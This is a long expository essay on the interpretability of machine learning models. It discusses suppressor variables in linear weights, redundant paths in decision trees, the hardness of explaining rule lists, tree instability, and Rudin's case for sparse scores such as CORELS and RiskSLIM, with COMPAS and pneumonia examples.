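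One might avoid the diagram by examining each feature separately, as the activation pattern in effect does, but this can miss features that matter only together. If two features are each 1 or −1 at random and the target is their product, neither alone gives any information about it. (Martin and Haufe use values of 0 and 1, for which the point doesn't quite hold, because each feature then does carry some information by itself.)

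### Formal tests for explanations

Haufe's group has since turned the suppressor problem into a general criticism of research on explanations. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) judge explanation methods by the statistical association property, a test from the group's earlier papers. A method passes if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target. Reading importance from linear weights fails this test, as in the electrode example, and many methods used to explain black boxes fail it too. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the importance that popular methods assign in a problem with two features, and found that most of the methods gave importance to the suppressor.

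Researchers often check an explanation by removing a supposedly important feature and seeing whether the model's accuracy falls. This check does not catch the error, because accuracy also falls when they remove a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to first ask what users need to know, then define that need formally, and only then design a method and test it on artificial data for which the correct answer is known.

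The group has also applied its test to more flexible models. In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) show that the curves of generalized additive models can also reflect suppression, and extend the activation pattern to them. Their case studies include COMPAS data and hospital records. In slides for a talk on this work, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) put a version of the electrode example under the heading "The illusion of 'intrinsic interpretability'". They also describe three kinds of feature in a model of hospital deaths. One kind predicts death by itself but isn't used in the full model, another is a plain suppressor, and a third is somewhat informative but has the opposite direction in the model.

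It is much less clear how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that this is hard to estimate and may vary widely between fields. The mathematical examples prove that irrelevant features can receive large weights, and the hospital data suggest that this happens in practice, but neither shows how often.

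The statistical association property is also the wrong test for some purposes. Suppose the second electrode comes loose and reads zero while the heartbeat continues. The model's output changes from s to s + d, and the interface may stop working. An engineer trying to prevent this has to know that the model depends on x₂. The weights show this dependence, so they are the correct explanation for the engineer, and an explanation that gave x₂ no importance would hide the danger. But if the heartbeat disappeared, both readings would lose the disturbance and the model would work as well as before. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the general point that a model trained to suppress noise need not get worse on data without the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues (2024) accept that a developer may just want a list of the features a model uses, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose.

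### Units and engineered features

Huber and colleagues make a broader case against calling linear models interpretable without conditions. They think the label often rests on nothing more than easy arithmetic. Their example is a rule that diagnoses cancer if

0.3 · tumour size in mm² + 0.4 · shape measure + 0.5 · percentage growth > 10

A weight depends on the unit of its input, so weights of 0.5 on growth and 0.3 on size don't show that growth matters more. If the clinic measures size in square centimetres instead of square millimetres, the weight on size becomes 30, but every diagnosis stays the same. Ranking inputs by their weights in this way has been called "quasi-explanation".

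This shows that people can misread weights, but a reader who keeps track of the units will not be misled. The weight of 0.3 points per square millimetre is the same rate as 30 points per square centimetre, and it can't be compared directly with 0.5 points per percentage point of growth because the units differ. Which feature matters more to the scores depends on how much each varies among the patients, as well as on its weight. If tumours at the clinic typically differ by 20 mm² in size and 4 percentage points in growth, size moves the score by 6 points and growth by 2, whatever the units. At a clinic where all the tumours are nearly the same size, growth would matter more.

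Huber and colleagues also object that a sum of size, shape and growth has no physical meaning. They say that three apples and four oranges make seven only if we count them as fruit, and that there is no obvious equivalent for blood pressure and temperature. But a shopper can add apples and oranges by multiplying each quantity by its price, and the weights similarly convert each feature into points. The points can acquire a meaning too, if someone checks what share of patients at each score turn out to have cancer.

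They make an exception for features that all measure the same property, such as temperature at different times, but they doubt that even a weighted sum of systolic and diastolic blood pressure has a clear meaning. This is a poor example, because doctors routinely estimate average arterial pressure as one third of the systolic value plus two thirds of the diastolic. Their objection is more convincing when they ask whether anybody would have cancer surgery because of such a rule. A patient deciding on surgery needs evidence that the rule is right, and being able to calculate the score doesn't provide it.

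Engineered features cause a more serious problem, since they can make it impossible to change one feature while the rest stay fixed. A model might include both age and age squared:

f = w₁ · age + w₂ · age²

If a linear model includes both age and age squared, with weights w₁ and w₂, neither weight alone gives the effect of being a year older, because both features change with age. Going from 40 to 41 changes the output by w₁ + 81w₂, and going from 60 to 61 changes it by w₁ + 121w₂. According to Lipton, FICO's features include yes-or-no variables for ranges of average account age. When an applicant moves from one range to another, the effect is the difference between the two weights. A reader who knows how the features were built can work out these effects easily enough.

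If a reader does not know what the features stand for, or if they are statistical compressions without names, she can't foresee how the model would respond to any change in an actual applicant. Räz treats heavily processed features, like missing ones, as a problem for understanding with the model. That seems too generous. A person who knows the weight on "component 2" but not what component 2 is understands only a formula about unnamed numbers. If asked about applicants, she would fail Räz's own test of foreseeing how the function behaves.

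### What the reader means to do with the weights

With named features and known units, the weights are enough to predict what the model will do, and they answer many of an auditor's questions. Take a hiring model that uses a test on which men score 5 points higher than equally able women:

f = test score − 5 · man

An auditor can see from the weights that a man and a woman with the same test score get different results, and by how much. If the law forbids any use of sex, that is all she needs to know. If she wants to know whether the model treats equally able people equally, she also needs to know about the test, because here the weight on sex corrects for a bias in the scores. Haufe and colleagues (2024) suggest that a model may use any protected attribute in this way, to cancel the attribute's influence on other features. A non-zero weight does not show whether the model is doing this or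 discriminating.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, draw a similar distinction for Shapley values, using linear models. One method of calculating them gives a feature no credit if its weight is zero. Another can give it credit because it is correlated with a feature the model does use. For the lender's model 2x₁, the first method gives all the credit to the income stated on the form, and the second divides it equally between the two records. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application. An applicant for credit wants to know what would change the lender's decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist studying genes that vary together cares little which of them the model happens to use, and wants an explanation that is true to the data.

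Even the biologist's explanation describes associations, but someone who wants to change an outcome has to know its causes. A genetic condition may produce a symptom that predicts it very well. Treating the symptom will lower the model's output by the amount its weight implies, without curing the condition.

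## What the path through a decision tree tells a reader

A linear model adds up all its features for every case. A decision tree uses only the features on one path, and anyone can turn that path into a rule. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, borrow a small textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read an article in an online discussion. The tree predicts "skips" for any long article. For a short article that starts a new thread it predicts "reads". For a short article that follows up an earlier one, it also tests the author, and predicts "reads" if the author is known and "skips" if not. A short follow-up by a known author goes through all three tests, which gives the rule

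short and follow-up and known author → reads

The rule has no exceptions, because any other article that meets the three conditions ends at the same leaf. In general, if a path has conditions ℓ₁, …, ℓₖ and ends in the prediction c, then for every possible input x

ℓ₁(x) and … and ℓₖ(x) → f(x) = c

A reader can rely on this without looking at the rest of the tree. She can also rely on what the path doesn't test. If the tree tests the article's topic elsewhere but not on this path, changing the topic cannot change this prediction.

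Räz argues that trees are interpretable mainly because they divide the possible inputs into boxes, each with one prediction. Each split cuts one box in two, so the answers along a path completely describe the box at its end, whereas many other ways of dividing a space would be hard to put into words. Räz adds that people find a chain of yes-or-no decisions easy to follow, and that training picks out the features that account for most of the variation in the data. He concedes that the chain of decisions concerns how the model computes a function, while his own account is about the function itself. He also limits the claim to small trees, since a tree that can grow indefinitely will fit any finite dataset perfectly.

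But the description of a box can include conditions that don't help explain the prediction, because neighbouring boxes may have the same prediction. In the example, a short article by a known author gets "reads" whether it starts a thread or follows one up. A rule that includes "follow-up" describes the box accurately, but it would be just as correct without that condition.

### Reasons with nothing left to drop

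For this article, "short" and "known author" together form a minimal sufficient reason, since they guarantee the prediction and neither would be enough alone. In symbols, a set of features S is sufficient for an input v if

for every x that agrees with v on S, f(x) = f(v)

Such a set explains why the model made this prediction, and a contrastive explanation explains why it didn't make another. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can alter the prediction if they change while the rest keep their values, and it also contains no unnecessary features. The prediction for the article has two contrastive explanations, each with a single feature. It would change to "skips" if the article were long or if its author were unknown. A minimal sufficient reason always shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, since otherwise one could alter the prediction and leave the sufficient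 reason intact. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) extends both definitions to models that predict numbers by counting only changes in the output above a chosen threshold.

Redundancy can be much greater than one condition in three. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of six warning signs, so the tree computes "x₁ or x₂ or … or x₆". It tests x₁, returns "refuse" if x₁ = 1, otherwise tests x₂, and so on. An applicant whose only warning sign is the sixth has the input 000001, and her path has six conditions. The last, x₆ = 1, is enough for refusal by itself, and the other five, x₁ = 0 to x₅ = 0, are facts in her favour.

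A different order of tests wouldn't help. Whichever feature the tree tests first, a "no" leaves the same problem with one feature fewer, so some path must go through all of them. Izza and colleagues use this argument to prove that, for any number of features m, there are functions for which every exact tree has a path that tests all m features when one would suffice. They also show that a tree is free of redundancy only if each of its paths is a minimal sufficient reason, which they argue few functions allow. (A tree for "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" is an example, since every path there needs both features.)

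However, the theorem is about single paths. With the six warning signs, a reader who looks at the whole tree can see that every "yes" leads straight to a refusal, and will understand the tree. The redundancy matters more when a reader cannot see it at a glance.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, give a less obvious case, a tic-tac-toe decision tree with eight leaves. Its five features record whether player X holds the centre (1), top left (2), bottom right (3), bottom left (4) and top right (5). On one board, X holds only the bottom right and top right of these five squares. The path for this board tests all five features and ends in the answer 1.

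We can find out which tests were necessary by looking at the three leaves with the opposite answer. The board differs from each in at least one feature.

| Conditions that lead to the answer 0 | Where the board differs |
|---|---|
| not centre, not top left, not bottom right | 3 |
| not centre, not top left, bottom right, not bottom left, not top right | 5 |
| not centre, top left, not bottom left, not top right | 2 and 5 |

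A sufficient reason has to block all three leaves, so it must contain a feature from every row. The first two rows require features 3 and 5, and feature 5 also blocks the last leaf. X holding the two right-hand corners is therefore enough to guarantee the answer, whatever the results of the other three tests on the path.

A case can also have several minimal sufficient reasons. If X holds all four corners but not the centre, the path tests only features 1, 2 and 4, and feature 1 is redundant. That leaves the top left and bottom left corners as the reason. The two right-hand corners, which the path never tests, would guarantee the same answer. Izza and colleagues mention these two reasons, but features 2 and 5 are also sufficient, as are features 3 and 4. They prefer reasons that lie on the path, because the others give little insight into how the tree reached its answer. The path is therefore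 a correct reason, but it may not be short and is often not the only one.

### How much redundancy learned trees have

Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets using both IAI, a recent tool designed to learn interpretable trees, and ITI, an older program. They limited the IAI trees to a depth of six and ran ITI with pruning but no depth limit. On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9 per cent in the ITI trees contained at least one redundant feature. These paths covered about a fifth of all possible inputs for IAI and well over a third for ITI.

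Redundancy varied widely between datasets. In the IAI tree for a dataset about cars, 86 per cent of the 22 paths were redundant, while none of the 61 paths were redundant in the tree for recognising handwritten digits. A larger tree for the same data can have a higher share of redundant paths. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), an earlier paper by the group, reports that 28 per cent of 53 paths were redundant in an IAI tree for predicting reoffending, compared with 53 per cent of 306 paths in the ITI tree.

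These figures count a path as redundant even if it has only one unnecessary feature. In the IAI tree for the COMPAS data, an average of 17 per cent of the features on a redundant path were unnecessary. The share can be much larger in deep trees. One ITI tree for thyroid disease had a path of length 40, for which five or six features were enough. This comparison exaggerates the number of unnecessary features, because ITI often tests the same feature several times on one path.

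All 24 decision trees that Izza and colleagues tabulate from textbooks, surveys and other papers contain redundant paths, which include tests that aren't needed for the prediction. So do trees that other researchers had optimised to be as small as possible. In one tree for predicting reoffending, the path for a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile ones tests his juvenile record, which does not affect the prediction for him.

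*No silver bullet* measures redundancy across the cases in each dataset, which is closer to what a user would see. It tests IAI trees of depth six and eight, ITI trees, and rule lists learned by the CN2 algorithm. For trees, the researchers assumed that a reader would give all the features on the path as the explanation. A program then removed features until it could remove no more, and they measured redundancy as the share removed. In the worst datasets, average redundancy reached about 60 per cent for IAI trees and about 50 per cent for CN2 lists, and was higher still for ITI trees. Typical datasets had less redundancy, and many included cases with none.

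The paper gives the example of a published decision tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, whose longest paths have 19 tests. On one of these paths, which ends in a diagnosis of disease, at least 10 of the 19 tests are redundant. A doctor who read the whole path to a patient would list more irrelevant findings than relevant ones.

*No silver bullet* concludes that most people could not find the short reasons by inspecting a tree. That is plausible for 19 tests, but the paper reports no experiment with readers. The researchers could not obtain the heart-disease tree in machine-readable form, so they found the ten redundant tests by hand. Even as specialists, they did not claim to have found every redundant test.

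### Why another answer is harder to reach in a rule list

A rule list looks at least as easy to read as a tree, but its rules depend on each other. Suppose a lender uses this list:

1. If the applicant is bankrupt, refuse.
2. If her income is above 50,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

An applicant who earns 60,000 and is not bankrupt gets a loan under rule 2. That rule mentions only her income, but a bankrupt applicant with the same income would never reach it, so a correct explanation must also include "not bankrupt". For rule lists, *No silver bullet* therefore builds an explanation from the conditions of the rule that applied and, for each earlier rule with a different answer, one feature that kept it from applying. Even this explanation can be redundant, because a later rule might give the same answer if the rule that applied were removed.

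For a tree, the question "why not another answer?" is simple to answer. We compare the case with the conditions leading to each leaf that gives a different answer, and see which features would have to change. In the tic-tac-toe example, changing feature 3 alone or feature 5 alone is enough. The third leaf would require changing features 2 and 5 together, which we can discard because changing 5 is enough. The work grows only with the number of leaves and features, so a computer can do it quickly even for a large tree.

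No such method is known for rule lists. *No silver bullet* proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any change of features would alter a list's answer. The proof encodes a standard logic puzzle as a list. In a rough loan version, the list begins with many rules that each refuse applicants with a particular combination of three traits, such as "rents, self-employed and under 25". The next rule approves anyone with a guarantor, and the last refuses everyone else. To get a loan, an applicant without a guarantor must find one and also have traits that avoid every refusal rule, but changing a trait to avoid one rule may make another apply.

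A rule that refuses any case with three particular traits requires at least one of them to be absent. Deciding whether any combination of traits can satisfy many such requirements is the satisfiability problem, the first problem proved NP-complete. A fast general method for finding combinations that a rule list accepts would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly. Checking a proposed change is easy because it only requires running the list on it.

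The difference arises because a path in a tree lists every condition a case must meet to reach a leaf, while a rule far down a list applies only to cases that match none of the earlier rules. A case can fail to match those rules in a vast number of ways.

*No silver bullet* concludes that it is unrealistic to expect people to answer "why not?" for rule lists. This follows, at most, for long lists. People can see without a computer how the bankrupt applicant could get a loan, and Rudin's three rules for predicting arrest are hardly more difficult. Marques-Silva's survey also notes that NP-hard problems are often quick to solve in practice, because modern programs handle many large cases that would be too hard in theory.

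### When the tree itself changes

A path also depends on the data that produced the tree. If two features are nearly tied for the first test, adding a few patients to the data can swap them, and every test below may then change too. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) illustrates this with 930 patients treated for sarcoma, a type of cancer. A tree trained on half of the training data to predict whether the tumour would return had a depth of four and used five features. A tree trained on all the training data had a depth of two and used two features, so at least three features that a doctor might have cited to patients had disappeared.

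This example doubled the data, so it does not show how sensitive trees are to a few extra patients. Bertsimas and Digalakis do, however, take an explanation from the statistician Leo Breiman that applies to small changes. When many different trees are almost equally accurate, a slight change in the data can change which one is best. Breiman gave trees an "A+" for interpretability, but he also worked on their instability. His best-known remedy was to average many trees, which makes the result much harder to read.

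Bertsimas and Digalakis instead choose a single tree that resembles many others. They train one collection of trees on part of the data and another on all of it, and measure how closely the paths of any two trees match. They then pick a tree from the second collection that is both accurate and close to the trees in the first. With this method, the sarcoma tree kept the same features when the data doubled, and one threshold moved by about 7 per cent of its feature's range.

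Across six medical datasets, the most stable of the trees that offered a good compromise were 38 per cent more stable than the most accurate trees, but their accuracy score was 0.76 rather than 0.80. This score is the chance that a tree ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The more stable trees also had 22 per cent fewer nodes, so in this case they were easier to read.

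Two trees that make exactly the same predictions can have different paths. A lender might approve only applicants with a steady job and no debts. One tree tests for the job first, and another tests for debts first. Both refuse an applicant with debts and no job, but her path is "no steady job" in the first tree and "has debts" in the second. Each path is a minimal sufficient reason for the refusal, and the order of the tests determines which one she is given.

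This happens with real data. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) looked for such trees in Rashomon sets, the collections of almost equally accurate models, for COMPAS and three other datasets. The paper gives an example of two trees that always make the same predictions but have very different feature importance rankings. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, prove that a computer can quickly check whether two trees are equivalent in this way. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) proposes keeping only one tree from each group of equivalent ones, in its sparsest form.

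Räz leaves instability out of his concept of interpretability, as he does the choice of features in linear models. This is reasonable for an applicant who wants to know how this year's tree classified her. But a doctor who uses the path to learn which features of a tumour matter would be mistaken to ignore instability, because next year's tree may use different ones.

### Is a tree that needs a program still interpretable?

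Defenders of trees can reply that a redundant path is still a correct reason. The heart patient whose doctor reads out 19 findings hears nothing false, and any other patient with the same 19 findings would get the same diagnosis. The redundant findings mainly take extra attention to follow, and for short paths the extra effort may be small. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, an extra line in a set of rules slowed people by about a second and did not significantly reduce their accuracy.

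Extra conditions can do more harm when people act on them. If a refusal path includes a redundant condition such as "rents her home", an applicant might buy a flat and find that the tree still refuses her. Removing redundant conditions only partly solves this problem. On the board where X holds all four corners, the top left is part of a minimal sufficient reason, but taking it away leaves the answer unchanged because the right-hand corners still guarantee it. Anyone who wants a different outcome therefore needs a contrastive explanation.

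*No silver bullet* also sets a very demanding standard. It counts a model as comprehensible only if a person can find, by hand, a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped. The reason must also hold for every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. Suppose a clinic's tree first tests sex, sends no men for a scan, and sends women if they are pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "pregnant" alone is not a sufficient reason, because the tree would not send a pregnant man. A reader who knows that the data contain no pregnant men can safely give the shorter reason. Other researchers have worked on definitions that account for such constraints.

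A doctor may want some of the conditions that the standard removes. "No fever" can reassure her that the patient was checked for fever, although the tree would have given the same answer with one. Whether a shorter reason is better depends on what she needs it for, which the logical definition does not take into account.

Where short reasons are useful, a program can find them almost instantly. Izza and colleagues needed an average of 0.06 seconds to remove the redundancy from an IAI tree and 0.29 seconds for an ITI tree, whereas training an IAI tree took 70 seconds on average. The program calculates its answer from the tree itself, so the answer is exact and can't be unfaithful in the way that a surrogate, a second model that imitates the first, can be.

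A tree that comes with such a program is still intrinsically interpretable by the usual definition, since no second model is involved. But the reader gets less than the label implies. She can follow the path herself and know that it guarantees the prediction. To learn which of its 19 tests mattered, she has to trust the program or compare the path with every leaf that has a different answer. That comparison takes a few minutes for eight leaves and perhaps days for several thousand.

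Izza and colleagues go further and conclude that trees deserve to be called interpretable because exact reasons are quick to compute, not because people can read short reasons off the paths. That would change what "interpretable" means. Exact reasons are just as quick to compute for the linear classifier with 10,000 weights, so it would count as interpretable too.

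## The case for small models built to be read

A doctor using a decision tree with 19 tests on a path may need a program to find the ones that mattered. Rudin would rather train a tree with so few tests that nobody needs the program. She doesn't think trees are automatically readable. She complains that CART and C4.5, two standard algorithms for building trees, might use 200 tests where five would be just as accurate, because they add tests one at a time and never look for the best combination.

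### Interpretability as a constraint on training

Designers who follow Rudin constrain the model during training. They often choose sparsity for tables of named features, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Sparsity makes no sense for photographs, because a few pixels aren't enough to identify a dog.

For rule lists and trees, she proposes searching for the model f that minimises

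(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × size(f)

The size is the number of rules or leaves, and λ is the price of each one. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error by at least one percentage point, which means ten fewer mistakes per thousand cases. Suppose a lender has three candidate lists:

| Rules | Error | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 0.370 | 0.343 |
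| 4 | 32.5% | 0.365 | 0.329 |
| 8 | 31% | 0.390 | 0.318 |

The four-rule list is the better choice at the higher value of λ, and the eight-rule list is better at the lower one. The designers have to set λ themselves, because it represents how much accuracy they would give up for a shorter model.

This penalty works against small groups. A rule that applies to 0.8 per cent of people can remove at most 0.8 points of error, so at λ = 0.01 the best list will never include it, even if it would correct every mistake about those people. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) use this fact to speed up their algorithm, CORELS, which searches for the best list.

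The search is hard because there are so many possible lists. With 122 candidate conditions, there are about 1.8 million ways to choose three in order and about 25 billion to choose five. CORELS avoids checking most of them. A case caught by an early rule keeps that rule's prediction, so later rules can't correct a wrong one. Suppose the best complete list so far has a total of 0.36 at λ = 0.01. A partial list with four rules that already misclassifies 33 per cent of cases will total at least 0.37 however it continues, so CORELS discards it and every list that begins the same way.

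CORELS usually finds the best list within seconds and proves it is the best within about ten minutes. If the best short list is inaccurate, the proof lets designers attribute the inaccuracy to the size limit rather than a careless search. But the proof covers only the training data and the candidate conditions that the researchers supplied. For the reoffending data, for example, they replaced the original age groups with narrower ones for young people.

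### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's main example is a three-rule list that CORELS produced to predict arrest within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

Angelino and colleagues compared lists like this with COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. They divided the records into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and they counted 5 or more as a prediction of arrest. On average, the rule lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 per cent. Accuracy varied much more between the ten parts than between the methods. Eight other algorithms, including random forests (averages of many trees), did not differ significantly from the rule lists either.

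All of these methods are wrong about a third of the time. Their similar accuracy may therefore reflect how little anyone can predict from such records, but COMPAS's long questionnaire still produced no measurable gain in accuracy in Broward County.

A reader can find faults in the list within a minute. For example, it predicts no arrest for a woman of 20 with two prior offences, because no rule applies to her. When she turns 21, the second rule applies and the list predicts an arrest, although the risk of reoffending generally falls with age. A defence lawyer could find this fault without a statistician, and a court that used the list would have to defend it.

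The list also makes it easier to argue about race. Angelino and colleagues included race among the features CORELS could use, but none of the best lists used it. Yet the lists, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted arrest more often for black defendants than for white ones. Readers can see a possible reason in the rules, which rely on youth and prior offences. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, against 2.6 for white defendants. Anyone can see that the list counts past crimes, and can then debate whether that is fair.

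The comparison somewhat favoured the rule lists, because Angelino and colleagues trained and tested them in the same county. COMPAS's maker, equivant, raised a similar problem about a two-question scale that other researchers had compared with COMPAS. It objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that nobody had tested the scale on an independent sample. CORELS was tested on defendants who were not in its training data but came from the same place and period.

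The list's creators do not want courts to adopt it either. Angelino and colleagues call their models "predictive only" because the models do not represent causes or weigh the harm of jailing someone needlessly against the harm of releasing someone dangerous. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, a later reply to critics, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) also say they are not recommending the list. They use it to show that a readable model can be as accurate as a secret one, and that people can criticise a model they can see.

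### Typing errors

Rudin's next argument concerns the people who fill in the forms. COMPAS comes with a questionnaire of more than 130 items. If each entry has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

So about 73 per cent of forms would contain a mistake, compared with about 3 per cent of forms that had only three entries, for age, sex and prior offences.

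equivant disputes the figure of 137 inputs that critics often cite. It says that most of the items concern a defendant's needs, and that the risk assessment "has six inputs only". But an input to the formula can itself combine many answers. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, list what the company's documentation gives for the score for violent reoffending. It uses two ages and three subscales, and the subscales draw on 26 questionnaire items. In their 2020 reply they accept that this score uses at most 26 of the 137 items. With 26 items, the share of forms with a relevant error falls from 73 to 23 per cent.

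Even 23 per cent overstates the share of wrong decisions, because many errors would barely change the score. A short list is more sensitive to each entry. If a clerk types four prior offences instead of three for a man of 40, the CORELS list's prediction changes, whereas one wrong answer among 26 might not affect the result. Simple scores do go wrong in practice. The Public Safety Assessment, an openly published score with nine factors, has been the subject of a lawsuit over a miscalculation.

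The better argument for short models is that the defendant can check them. He knows his age and record, so he can redo the calculation. He can't do this with COMPAS, and outsiders have struggled to confirm even its general form. The developer's guide prints an equation in which the violence score falls by a fixed amount for each year of age. Rudin and her two colleagues plotted the lowest score at each age in the Broward data, and the points formed a curve. They should have formed a straight line if the equation was right and most ages included someone with the lowest possible value on every other input. The developer replied that the guide's description was informal.

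This is an argument against secrecy more than against complexity. A lawyer could check a published formula with 26 items in an afternoon, though the work would be tedious.

### Scores with whole-number points

Many doctors already use small models. The CHADS₂ score for stroke gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. A 78-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure scores three points, for which the score's table gives a risk of 5.9 per cent. A panel of experts chose the features and the points.

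Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, present an algorithm, RiskSLIM, that learns such scores from data. It minimises a version of Rudin's objective in which the size is the number of features with non-zero points, and the points must be small whole numbers. In place of the share of mistakes it uses the logistic loss, which heavily penalises a confident prediction that turns out to be wrong. The total score s then gives a probability:

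p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression to whole numbers, the obvious shortcut, can badly distort the model. Weights of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 become 1, 0, 0 and 0, so three of the four features disappear. Some designers therefore multiply all the weights first so that the largest becomes 5. If the largest was 1, a person whose score was 1 and risk was 73 per cent now has a score of 5 and a stated risk of 99 per cent. People stay in roughly the same order, but the probabilities are badly wrong.

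Ustun and Rudin compared these methods on records of 22,530 released prisoners, limiting each model to five features. In the table, ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested scores higher than one who was not. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated risk and the observed rate of rearrest.

| Method | Features used | Ranking | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
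| Rounding | 1 | 0.555 | 7.3% |
| Multiplying, then rounding | 5 | 0.692 | 24.2% |
| RiskSLIM | 5 | 0.699 | 2.4% |

RiskSLIM had the best calibration on five of six datasets and the best ranking on five. These results show that optimising a short score is better than rounding one, but not that a short score can match a large model, because every method was limited to five features.

The optimisation is also slow. Within 20 minutes, RiskSLIM proved its answer optimal on two of the six datasets, but on a spam dataset it could not rule out a considerably better score. *FasterRisk* (2022), which describes a later algorithm for the same task, identifies speed on larger problems as RiskSLIM's main difficulty.

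2HELPS2B, a RiskSLIM score used in hospitals, estimates a patient's risk of seizures from the first hour of an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Five findings are worth one point each, and a sixth is worth two. One hour of monitoring is enough for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1, and 24 hours for a score of 2. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes adding the score to EEG reports at three hospital campuses in Texas.

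Monitoring of patients without seizures fell from an average of about 27 hours in the two months before the change to between 22 and 24 hours in each of the four months after it. Valaparla and colleagues report a 22.5 per cent reduction, but that matches a comparison of the higher of the two earlier monthly figures with the lowest of the four later ones. Comparing the averages gives about 16 per cent. All 18 patients who had seizures after the change scored above 2, so none was labelled low-risk.

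Doctors often monitored patients for longer than recommended for their score. Patients with a score of 0 were monitored for an average of 16.4 hours instead of the recommended one hour. Some had suffered cardiac arrest, and their doctors may have wanted the EEG to judge their chances of recovery, which the score does not measure. Rudin considers this kind of adjustment a major advantage of readable models, since users who know what a score includes can allow for what it leaves out. The Texas study can't show that doctors made this adjustment, or that readability reduced monitoring time, because a black box that gave the same recommendations might have had the same effect.

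### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case for readable models comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) reports that a neural network was the most accurate model. But another team had trained a rule-learning system on the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia.

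The doctors recognised the reason. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule matched the records, but using it to decide admissions would have sent home patients whose survival depended on hospital treatment. The project did not use the neural network on patients, because the network had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

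Caruana and colleagues later trained a generalized additive model, with added terms for some pairs of features, on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It was at least as accurate as a random forest. Its graphs showed the asthma effect again, along with lower predicted risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Doctors could remove or redraw a suspicious term without retraining the rest of the model.

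Reading the model revealed the association, but the explanation came from doctors who knew how hospitals treated asthma. Nothing in the graph distinguishes a protective disease from one whose patients get better care. The doctors noticed the rule because it was absurd. If treatment had made a dangerous condition look harmless rather than protective, they might have found the graph reasonable and not questioned it.

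Removing the asthma term does not fully solve the problem either. The edited model assigns a patient with asthma the same risk as an otherwise identical patient without it, but her risk at home is probably higher. Estimating that risk requires knowing what would happen without intensive care.

*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) proposes building readable models around a diagram of causes. A separate additive model or short formula predicts each variable from its direct causes alone. For pneumonia, one model would predict the level of care from asthma and other conditions, and another would predict death from those conditions and the care received. A doctor could then set the care to "none" and see how the predicted risk of death changes. This requires records of the care and some comparable patients who went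 without it. It also requires the right diagram, and Zapata Gonzalez accepts that nobody can confirm in practice that a diagram is exactly correct.

### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin uses the Rashomon set to argue that we can expect accurate simple models even in fields where nobody has looked for them. The set contains all models whose accuracy is within some chosen distance of the best. It is named after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give different accounts of the same events. If the data are limited, many different models may fit them almost equally well. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model.

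In an extreme example, a lender sorts applicants into 20 groups and predicts either repayment or default for each, which allows 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different models. Repayment and default are so evenly balanced that changing the prediction for any one group lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points. A model can then differ from the best one on up to ten groups and stay within one point of its accuracy, and 616,666 models do. For any simple rule, such as "refuse everyone under 30", either the rule or its opposite differs from the best model on ten groups or fewer, so the Rashomon set contains at least one of them.

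But the best model in this example is right only 51 per cent of the time. Simple models do as well as complex ones because nothing predicts repayment. At the other extreme, if the outcome is fully determined by whether an applicant has an odd number of traits out of 20, no short rule list comes close to the best model. Rudin's argument is about the cases in between. She presents it as probable, not guaranteed, and says she "suspect[s]" that large Rashomon sets are common.

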